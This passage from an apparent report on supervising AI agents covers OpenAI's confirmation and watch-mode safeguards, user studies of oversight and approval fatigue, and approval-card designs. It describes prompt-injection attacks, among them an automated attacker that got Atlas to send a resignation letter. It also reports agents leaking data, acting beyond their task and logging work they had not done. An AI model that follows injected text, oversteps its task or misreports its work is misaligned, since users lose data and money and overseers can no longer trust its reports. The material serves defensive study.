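| Operator | Searching, going to a checkout | Purchases, emails, deletions | Work on some sites, such as email | Bank transactions, stock trades, high-stakes decisions |
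| ChatGPT agent | Research, writing reports | Purchases, emails, changes to permissions | Browsing in signed-in email or bank accounts | Account transfers, gambling, regulated goods |
| Atlas | Filling a shopping cart | Purchases, emails | Work on sensitive sites | Presumably as for ChatGPT agent |
| Dots | Read-only research in connected apps | Sign-ins, payments, bookings | Impractical for background work | Money transfers, password changes |

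The last entry for Atlas is a guess. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI's launch post mostly relied on the document it had published for ChatGPT agent to cover prompt injection, so ChatGPT agent's refusals probably carried over to Atlas too.

Purchases stayed on the list of actions to confirm throughout, but the treatment of bank transfers changed more. Operator was meant to refuse tasks that involved one, whereas a dot can work on the task and then hand the transfer itself to the user. The user makes the payment in both cases, but with a dot they may make it on a page the dot chose, and a misled dot could have chosen the wrong one.

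OpenAI introduced confirmations mainly because agents make mistakes even without an attacker. Before adding safeguards, it ran Operator on 100 prompts similar to the tasks it expected from users. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and the user could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially severe: Operator emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and twice removed labels from emails in bulk. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. That estimate presumably assumes an attentive user, since a confirmation would have stopped the email only if the user had read the recipient's name.

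### What confirmation recall measures

OpenAI tested whether its agents asked when they should. The measure is recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{cases where the agent asked and should have}}{\text{all cases where it should have asked}}$$

Operator's average recall was 92 percent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91 percent for Operator's successor. OpenAI calls that an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many cases as failures. Recall was almost perfect for the most serious actions.

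Recall doesn't measure how often an agent asks for confirmation unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent, but its users would soon stop reading the questions. Neither card reports a rate of unnecessary confirmations.

The results for ChatGPT agent date from July 2025 and describe a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. The card compares it with two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and the other on the newer o3.

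| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before an action that needed confirmation | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Asked before editing permissions | 100% | Not given | Not given |
| Asked before a financial transaction | 100% | Not given | Not given |
| Asked before a high-stakes message | 99.9% | Not given | Not given |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 82% | 89% |
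| Resisted leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Resisted fetching private data and leaking it | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 92% | 98% |

The newest agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator at resisting data theft, and worse than both versions of Operator at refusing high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. When it failed to refuse a transfer, it was still supposed to ask the user before making it, which is a good reason to require both refusal and confirmation.

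### Whether a misled agent still asks

The 100 percent recall figure for financial transactions probably applies to ordinary tasks, not to an agent that a hostile page has already misled. OpenAI lists the recall results under the risk that the agent makes a mistake, separately from the injection tests, and mentions no attack in describing them.

Under attack, the agent could fail in two ways at once. In the tests that required it to fetch private data and send it out, ChatGPT agent failed to resist 33 percent of the time. Suppose that a misled agent still asked the user in 91 percent of cases. It would then leak data without asking in

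$$0.33 \times 0.09 \approx 0.03$$

or about 3 percent of such tests. If the page also convinced the agent that there was nothing to ask about, the figure could be as high as 33 percent. OpenAI's two results don't reveal which is closer. They also cover only the model's own behavior, without the monitors and filters that OpenAI puts around it.

An agent can also ask for approval in a way that misleads the user. In one example from the Operator card, the user told Operator to check Gmail. Operator reported an email "from you" with a link to a survey that the user had supposedly asked it to complete, and asked whether to go ahead. OpenAI presents this as an injection it had mitigated, and Operator did stop before opening the link. But its question repeated the attacker's story as fact. A user who was sure they hadn't sent the email would be suspicious, but a busy user might assume they had forgotten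 sending it. The agents in Hossen's experiment similarly recommended the attacker's access request to the user as a next step.

An attack on Atlas raises a harder question about confirmations. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained by trial and error. The attacker could test each idea on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and try again. One successful attack began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, it instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

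According to the same post, OpenAI designed Atlas to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, but the company's account of the attack mentions no such request. If the agent sent the letter without asking, the injection overrode that rule as well as the user's task. By the time OpenAI published the example, it had trained a new version of the model against similar attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

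A rule the model has learned can fail when the model is misled. But the service in Hossen's experiment rejected every unauthorised grant even when the agent was completely misled.

### Watch mode and the absent user

On some sites, OpenAI's watch mode required users to supervise the agent as it worked, as well as approve the final step. When Operator was on an email service, for instance, it paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. ChatGPT agent launched with the same mode. Once its visual browser entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. That was sensible, because an instruction the agent reads in a mailbox may affect what it later does on another site.

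Atlas had a watch mode that was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites unless the user kept the tab active, according to a post by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, the day after the launch. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a bank's website, watch mode didn't start on either, and Atlas kept working even after he switched to another application. Two attempts are too few to tell how often the feature failed, and OpenAI may not have classed those pages as sensitive, but a user who relied on the pause would have had no protection on them.

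Even a working watch mode detects only whether the user is present, not whether they are following what the agent does. An attentive user could have stopped Comet partway through Brave's demonstration, but someone with the right tab open while distracted by a phone call would have satisfied watch mode without noticing anything. Willison compares watch mode to a car with driver assistance that requires hands on the wheel.

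An always-on agent can't depend on such a pause. Reynar (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that a dot "can work towards your goals 24/7" in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*. Under Operator's rule, a dot checking email overnight would stop as soon as it opened the inbox and wait until morning. If OpenAI let it continue, nobody would be watching. A dot therefore needs controls that work while its user is asleep, such as limits on its tools, requests that can wait for an answer, and a record of what it did.

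Operator already had one automatic pause that didn't require a watching user. A separate monitor checked the screen for injections and stopped the agent when it flagged one. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 76 of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. Those are good results, but because hostile pages are rare, most stops could still be false alarms. If one screen in 1,000 contained an injection, the monitor would stop the agent about four times per 1,000 screens, and roughly three of those stops would be false alarms. A user at the keyboard could clear each one in seconds, but a background agent could be stuck for hours until the user returned.

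### What a dot does before and after it signs in

A dot has its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes a dot's permissions in detail, based on OpenAI's help pages. Since 2 December, a dot can sign in to supported websites with a login the user has saved, once the user approves. With the password manager 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves the sign-in. OpenAI says that the AI model never sees the password.

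As with Browserbase's login system, the agent has no password to type into a fake login page, and the user has a chance to notice the wrong address. This doesn't protect passwords that a user leaves in a document or pastes into the chat, and OpenAI advises users never to paste them.

The user approves a login only once, however. The dot then stays signed in, even after it finishes the task, until the session expires or the user clears the cookies in the settings. An attacker could try to exploit that access through a page the dot reads later. Clearing the cookies after each sensitive task would end the access, but few people are likely to do that, because they bought the assistant to save time.

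OpenAI says that after the login, a dot is designed to ask before a payment or a booking, and that the user must personally carry out the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money". Those examples leave it unclear how some other important actions are handled. Granting a third-party app access to a mailbox can do as much damage as changing a password, but it is not among the examples that Xcelcor quotes.

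Users can also choose whether the dot asks before opening each new site. Xcelcor tells readers to "keep" the "Always ask" setting, which suggests that it is the default. OpenAI does not recommend the alternative, "Always allow". Asking first could stop a dot from following a link to an attacker's page, but it would not protect against a malicious comment or email on a site the user has already allowed.

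Dots also remember more than OpenAI's earlier agent did. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with its memory off so that an injection couldn't steal information from that memory. A dot shares memories with ChatGPT, and users can't currently view or delete its individual memories, according to Xcelcor. They can turn the sharing off, but that doesn't erase what the dot already has. If a false phone number for the user's bank got into the dot's memory, the user might have no way to find it before the dot repeated it.

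### Work that nobody requested

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". When a user isn't giving it tasks, a dot looks through the user's connected apps for ways to help. Reynar reports that it uses read-only tools for this. He also repeats OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

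Under Meta's rule, background research gives the dot untrusted input and private access but not outside action, as long as the read-only tools can't send anything out. A hostile email could still influence which jobs the dot proposes, for example by leading it to prepare payment of an invoice the user never owed. The user would then see a proposal from their own assistant rather than a stranger's email. They would also have no earlier request to compare it with, unlike someone who asked for a summary and got a question about a payment.

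OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. One way to choose is through Custom Rules, where users set preferences for when a dot may act. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists Custom Rules as one control and a separate check before a dot acts as another.

A user might want a rule that separates looking for options from committing to one. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* contrasts finding a cheaper internet deal with signing the user up with the new provider. How such a rule is enforced probably matters more than how it is worded. A rule that is only more text for the model to read is comparable to the instruction Hossen gave Haiku 4.5, after which seven of ten attacks still worked. If software outside the model applies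 the rule to each action, text on a hostile page can't override it.

The separate check could supply that enforcement, as the classifier in Claude in Chrome does by comparing each action with the user's request. That comparison is harder when a dot starts a job unprompted, because the check has only the user's general goals and any rules they have written to compare the action with. The goal of keeping a freelancer's accounts in order, for example, covers sending an invoice to a publication but might also cover a payment to a fraudster.

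After the dot finishes a task, the user can review the steps it took in its Activity view. Xcelcor suggests checking this view once a week. A weekly check may catch an unwanted subscription while the user can still cancel it, but would come too late to stop a message to a client.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it will probably never stop every prompt injection. A year later, according to Xcelcor, OpenAI said its defences for Dots reduce the risk of unwanted actions but "do not eliminate it".

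OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which someone manipulates a person with a plausible story. One 2025 attack, written as a friendly work email about a restructuring, succeeded in 50 percent of tests when the user made a particular request. A filter that scans incoming text would usually miss such an email, because recognising it is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to judge. OpenAI therefore wants systems that limit the damage when manipulation succeeds.

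It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and a few of the lies will work. A sensible company trains its staff but also uses software to cap refunds, which limits how much it can lose to one lie.

For agents, OpenAI looks for the combination of what it calls a source and a sink. The source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page. The sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link. One of its defences, Safe Url, targets the sink and is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

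Safe Url targets leaks that a rule about emails and posts would miss, such as Zenity's theft of files from Comet by loading a web page. It also shows the user the data that would leave, which gives them something specific to judge. It would help less with the resignation letter, because the letter goes to the user's own employer and an attacker who wants the user to lose their job doesn't need to receive any secrets.

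OpenAI's argument is persuasive, and it matches David C's advice to limit agents with controls outside the model. It also provides a standard for judging OpenAI's own products. A cap on refunds works even if the worker believes everything the customer says. Training a model to ask before sending an email doesn't guarantee that it will ask, because an attacker can manipulate the model.

### Who has to notice the attack

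OpenAI also recommended that Atlas users browse logged out whenever a task didn't need an account, check confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. It warned them against asking an agent to review all their emails and take whatever action is needed, because so much freedom makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent.

Willison approved of logged-out mode but objected to Stuckey's advice to use logged-in mode for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. He called such security decisions "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". He was also unimpressed by OpenAI's layers of protection. In his view, even 99 percent protection is inadequate, because a determined attacker will look for the one way through.

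Stuckey's long-term goal was for people to trust an agent with their browser as they would a capable, security-aware friend. Willison replied that he would lend a friend his signed-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it. An AI system faces no such consequences, so the user bears any loss unless the company agrees to.

OpenAI can answer part of this criticism. It monitors its whole user base for new attacks, which no individual could do and which Willison praised. With Dots, it also hides saved 1Password logins from the model and leaves money transfers to the user. There are also questions that only the user can answer for certain, such as whether they meant to buy a particular pair of shoes.

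It is unfair to ask users questions they have no way to answer. They can't tell whether a site is safe for an agent, since even a reputable site may carry hidden instructions. A company can judge this much better, or design the agent so that nobody has to.

Dots also make it harder to follow OpenAI's older advice to give narrow instructions, because users can do that only for work they have requested. Reynar quotes OpenAI promoting dots as assistants that bring finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". For such unrequested work, users have to exercise caution through the settings beforehand and each approval afterwards. Someone else may even decide whether they have a dot available. According to OpenAI, eligible business, education and healthcare organisations on its larger plans have had dots by default since 18 November unless an administrator opts out.

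## A study of people supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Rules, pauses and approvals all depend on a person being able to tell when an agent is going wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do so on web pages that mislead through their design. The paper came out in September 2025 and appeared at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, in 2026.

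Dark patterns are manipulative designs, such as the grocer's pre-selected membership, that steer people towards choices against their interests. Unlike many injections, they appear on the page the supervisor sees.

### Six agents and 16 dark patterns

The team built websites in the style of Amazon, Instagram and YouTube. Each site had one dark pattern and one ordinary task, such as buying a product or posting a comment. The team tested six agents. Four combined a general-purpose model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) with the Browser Use harness. The other two were commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use.

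All six agents resisted false urgency, scarcity claims and attempts to shame the user, but they rarely recognised these as tricks. No agent identified more than six of the 16 patterns in its written reasoning, and most identified three or four. An agent that picks the first reasonably priced item will ignore a countdown timer without treating it as suspicious. The same habit would hurt the user on a page where the first item is the bad deal.

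Even when an agent noticed a problem, it often did nothing about it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, but left it ticked. On another site, Claude 3.7 saw that its cart contained a duplicate item and went to the checkout anyway. Tang and colleagues think the agents prioritized finishing the task over protecting the user, though they concede that an agent's written reasons may not be what drove its choice.

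All four general-purpose models failed on pre-selected options and forced disclosure of data. Operator and Claude Computer Use stopped at those points and asked the user. Operator had the best record of the six, avoiding 11 patterns by itself and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

### The same websites with a person watching

In the second phase, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator. The team varied the order and didn't tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. Overseeing resembled OpenAI's watch mode, except that participants watched a recording of Operator at work. The team counted letting the video play as approval and skipping the rest as an objection.

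The table covers half of the patterns and gives the percentage of people who avoided the manipulation in each. Each percentage comes from only 10 to 12 people.

| Dark pattern | Operator by itself | People alone | People overseeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the cart | Avoided | 70% | 100% |
| Choice that leads somewhere unexpected | Avoided | 70% | 92% |
| Misleading claims about what others chose | Avoided | 100% | 91% |
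| Pre-selected option | Asked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded option | Asked | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of data | Asked | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | Asked | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | Asked | 40% | 25% |

Averaged over all 16 patterns, avoidance rose from 72 percent to 85 percent. The paper reports that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised, but its figures show an improvement on only ten patterns. Supervisors did worse on two, and everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions on the other four.

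Supervisors often succeeded by stopping a run that looked odd, for example when Operator didn't scroll through the terms and conditions. They could avoid a manipulation this way without identifying it. Stopping a run could also help against prompt injection, but it leaves the errand unfinished, so the user has to do it themselves or start again.

Some of the improvement was probably due to Operator rather than the supervisor. On the 11 patterns that Operator had avoided by itself, supervisors avoided 98 percent on average, against 90 percent for people working alone. On the five where Operator had stopped to ask, supervisors avoided 54 percent on average and people working alone avoided 33 percent. If the recordings matched Operator's behavior in the first phase, the result depended most on human judgement in those five cases, and supervisors still accepted the manipulation nearly half the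 time.

### What the supervisors missed

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed any manipulation. They answered "no" after 59 percent of the tasks they did alone and 66 percent of those where they supervised the agent. With 176 tasks in each condition, the difference is about 12 answers, which could be chance.

The interviews give better evidence that attention narrowed. Four participants said they had looked only at the item Operator selected, so they missed manipulative claims about other products. Two inspected only the tab Operator had opened. One accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then revisited the site, saw that the bags might be too small and said they would have chosen differently. Tang and colleagues call this narrowing attentional tunneling. A supervisor mostly checks whether the agent's next step makes sense, while someone shopping alone has to look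 at the alternatives to choose.

The display made this worse. It showed Operator's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight people described switching between the two, often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had chosen something. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Working out the agent's reasons left people less time to read the page.

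In a follow-up by many of the same researchers, 48 participants supervised agents on live websites. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of organising that supervision. The choice of method affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected their ability to correct one they could see. Methods built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve people's interventions to the same degree. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that a decision was needed.

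### The decisions people wanted to keep

Participants in the first study were happy to delegate searching, finding settings and filling in forms. They wanted to make consequential decisions themselves, especially about money that would be hard to get back. They also wanted to choose when there were several reasonable options. Operator asked before placing an order but picked the product by itself, which frustrated them. One participant wanted the agent to present its top three choices and wait.

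These preferences don't match the mistakes people made very well. Supervisors did worst on registration, disguised information and forced disclosure, where people often risk losing personal data rather than money. Yet one participant wanted the agent to fill in their personal information because it saved time. Tang and colleagues recommend that a person also keep control of disclosing personal data and accepting legal terms. In the LoginTrap experiment, agents typed private data into fake login pages in most tasks, which is another reason to do so.

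However, people who keep a decision for themselves may not make it well. People working alone avoided forced disclosure only 25 percent of the time and disguised information only 20 percent of the time, less often than when they supervised Operator. Several missed the disguised information because they were scanning for anything that stood out. Handing such decisions back to users without helping them decide could leave them worse off.

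Supervision was easier in the experiment than in real use because participants watched recordings without the long waits during which attention tends to drift, and each session lasted only about an hour. But participants couldn't take over the browser, which made supervision harder, and they had little to lose because the personal data was invented. The sample was small, and almost all participants had a university degree. The agent, Operator, dates from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced it.

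The avoidance rates in this study also don't show how often people would catch injections, because when an injection is hidden, the supervisor can judge only what the agent does next.

### Checking the work afterwards

Many people won't want to watch an agent work at all. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, eight of the 12 wanted to do something else while the agent ran, then review the result.

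The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone. Participants ran three set tasks at once. Together with the agent, they got one of nine pizza orders and five of ten tuna recipe collections wrong. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

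The one failed pizza order shows the danger of relying on an agent's own record. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The second study compared three displays for reviewing an answer after the agent had finished. People recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow reasonable steps and still misread a price, and that kind of error is hard to find in a flowchart.

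In the final study, the team added the checklist to the agent's full log, linked each item to its evidence, and compared this version with the ordinary log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They were right 77 percent of the time with the checklist version and 73 percent with the ordinary log.

The published results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from two correct answers they had rejected when using the ordinary log. When they did find an error, they found it faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the new display also made them more confident when they missed an error, with an average rating of 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary log.

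Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent mistakenly reported as met also got a check mark.

These were web tasks, so the findings apply fairly directly to an agent that looks things up, but less to one that buys or sends something. In the last two studies, a participant who found an error could reject the answer, but an email can't be rejected after it is sent. Reviewing the action before the agent takes it would help more, though the reviewer could still mistake a reasonable-looking process for a correct result.

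### Errors that pass the obvious checks

Programmers ought to be better at supervising agents, since checking work is part of their job. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the defect. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

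Participants readily dealt with the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory tests, but often the check could not have revealed the error. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily show this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

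An order confirmation is much like a passing test. It shows that the purchase went through, but it may not show that the agent chose the right size or declined the insurance. Looking over the page probably helps little unless the user compares specific details with what they wanted. Web users have one advantage over the programmers because they are checking against their own wishes rather than somebody else's requirements. But programmers can rerun their code with different inputs, while few people would repeat a hotel booking to check that the agent made it correctly.

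The 39 percent figure shouldn't be applied to web tasks, because detection varied from 8 percent on one programming task to 75 percent on another. It also improved after participants saw how their first solutions had done, from 28 percent of silent defects fixed in the first round to 51 percent in the second, though practice may account for part of the gain. Participants checked about as often in the second round, but more of their checks were aimed at something that could be wrong.

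Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. If the result holds up, it is a problem for supervising a reliable web agent, because hundreds of uneventful tasks might separate one failure from the next.

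### How often people say yes

Outside the laboratory, people approve almost everything. The largest figures come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals bypassed.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. The company concedes that most requests are probably safe but still interprets the rate as a sign that users click approve by reflex. It also reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything. People may find a plan easier to judge than a single command. They may also reject plans as a matter of taste, which would be little evidence that they can spot danger.

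In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier that automatically reviews actions blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

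The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than someone whose files were at risk. The company also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making automated review the default in Claude Code. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but notes that automated review still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

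Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

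Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, which neither comparison covered, in a separate study commissioned by the company. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review on. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even with permission checks bypassed, so there were almost no successful attacks for the review to prevent.

Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the request had not made its effect clear. Some users had turned approvals off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts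 in a session. The reports come only from people who chose to report something, so they can't show how common these problems are.

A long run of approvals therefore doesn't prove that the user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. Refusing can also be frustrating. One interviewee turned down several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had meant to set.

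Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, particularly during complex tasks. This may be a sensible use of limited attention if users can recognise trouble when it appears, but the silent defects are a reason to doubt that they always can.

### Email, travel and purchases

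In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, with no attacker involved.

One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 40 percent of the seven extra actions. Some of those approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 people did. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Each person spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds per decision.

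A second group decided only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had passed on to them, including all seven extra ones. They approved 46 percent of those.

The third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was already working. When it asked about an extra action, they approved 67 percent of the time. Of this group's 245 extra actions, 148 went ahead, 133 of them because a person had said yes.

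This complicates the usual remedy for approval fatigue, which is to ask less often. The third group answered about 11 requests each instead of 18 and still let more through. The groups aren't fully comparable, because Yan added people to the third group after the random assignment and each person's rules determined which requests they saw. Because they wrote the rules themselves, these participants may have assumed that any request they saw was probably acceptable, but the experiment did not test this. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other two groups.

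## Two designs for approval requests that show what will happen

An approval request is informative only if its description matches the action and does not come from the page. Otherwise, even a user who reads it carefully can be misled. Two designs from late 2026 build the description from sources that an attacker can't rewrite. The Verifiable Action Card uses details of the action the browser is about to perform, and consequence-oriented approval also uses what the agent did earlier in the task.

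### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, presented the card in September as part of a working browser for AI agents. It covers actions that are hard to take back, such as sending, paying, posting or deleting, and works in five steps:

1. When the agent is about to click, the browser's own code examines the button or link and the form around it. It records the type of action, the destination site, the recipient, the amount and any attached file.
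2. The code decides from the structure of the form, not from the button's label, whether the click would commit the user to something.
3. It compares the recipient and amount with the user's typed request. It marks the action as high risk if the user never mentioned them, or if the user only asked the agent to read something.
4. The browser displays these facts on a card in its own interface, which the page can't alter. High-risk actions carry a warning, and "Deny" is the default. Routine ones need a single tap.
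5. After the user approves, the code checks the outgoing request. If the recipient or amount has changed, it stops the action and asks again.

In the paper's notation, the description is

$$\sigma = g(\theta(a), I)$$

where $\theta(a)$ stands for the actual details of action $a$, and $I$ for the user's typed request. The model writes none of it. In one test case, a user asks to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the pending action would send 5,000 to a stranger. The card shows a transfer, the stranger's address and the amount, with a warning.

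The team tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, with five language models. Attacks succeeded 78 percent of the time with no approval step, 72 percent with an ordinary confirmation that used the page's own label, and 0 percent with the card. Agents completed 78 percent of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80 percent with no approval step.

A program played the user and refused every action that the card marked as high risk. The zero therefore shows that the software flagged or stopped every attack the agents attempted, but a real person might approve an action despite the warning. The sample was also small. The 293 trials covered four conditions, so the trials with the card probably included only about 40 attacks.

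Real users would also see more warnings than the test suggests. In the test's legitimate tasks, the user's request included any outside recipient or amount. Someone who asks an agent to buy running shoes rarely states the price, so under the published rule almost every purchase would count as high risk. A request to "email Sarah" would also trigger a warning, unless the user typed her address or its domain. People would soon learn to dismiss a warning that appeared on most of their errands.

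The card doesn't cover leaks that an agent causes just by opening a web address, which is how Zenity took files through Comet. It also has no field for the app or the scope of an access grant, so a user facing one of the near misses in Hossen's experiment would need the service's own screen to see those details.

### Finding out what an action will do

Even an accurate copy of a request may not show its effect. A message to a mailing list, for example, reaches whoever is on the list when it goes out, which may include people who joined after the user approved it. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a 2026 workshop paper, calls this stale consent. The paper proposes EffectGuard, which works out the effect in a dry run, asks the user to approve that effect, and checks it again immediately before execution. Across 1,377 actions proposed by language models, approving the request alone let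 through a broader, unsafe effect 7.8 percent of the time, while EffectGuard let through none.

Another way to learn the effect is to carry out the action and undo it if necessary. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that does this for coding agents. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives an AI approver a short report of what changed, and restores the old state if the approver refuses. In tests where the harm was hidden inside a tool, it occurred in 8 of 102 tasks with Caper, compared with 36 with the best of six existing systems. Caper cuts off outbound network access during the trial run because it can't undo anything that leaves the copy. A web agent can't try out a payment this way, so its browser has to predict the effect or get it from the service.

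### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

An approval request can describe the next step accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) presents consequence-oriented approval, a design that addresses this problem.

In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

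A request about that step shows an approved recipient, a permitted action and an ordinary file name. The Verifiable Action Card would probably classify it as routine if the user had given the auditor's address, because the user asked the agent to send the auditor a file. A request about the outcome quotes the user's restriction, names the file and recipient, and states that the file contains data built from raw invoice rows, with links to the recorded events behind that statement. This lets the user see the conflict, but the request does not label the action a violation, so the user still has to judge.

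The history comes from a monitor that records what the agent's tools actually did, not what the agent says it did. If the agent makes a file $z'$ from inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the monitor carries over the recorded ancestry $L$ of every input:

$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup L(z_k)$$

The sources of report.csv therefore include the raw invoices. A legitimate file of totals would have the same sources, so the monitor also needs to record whether the agent copied the rows or added them up. When the record is incomplete, the monitor reports the result as unknown instead of safe.

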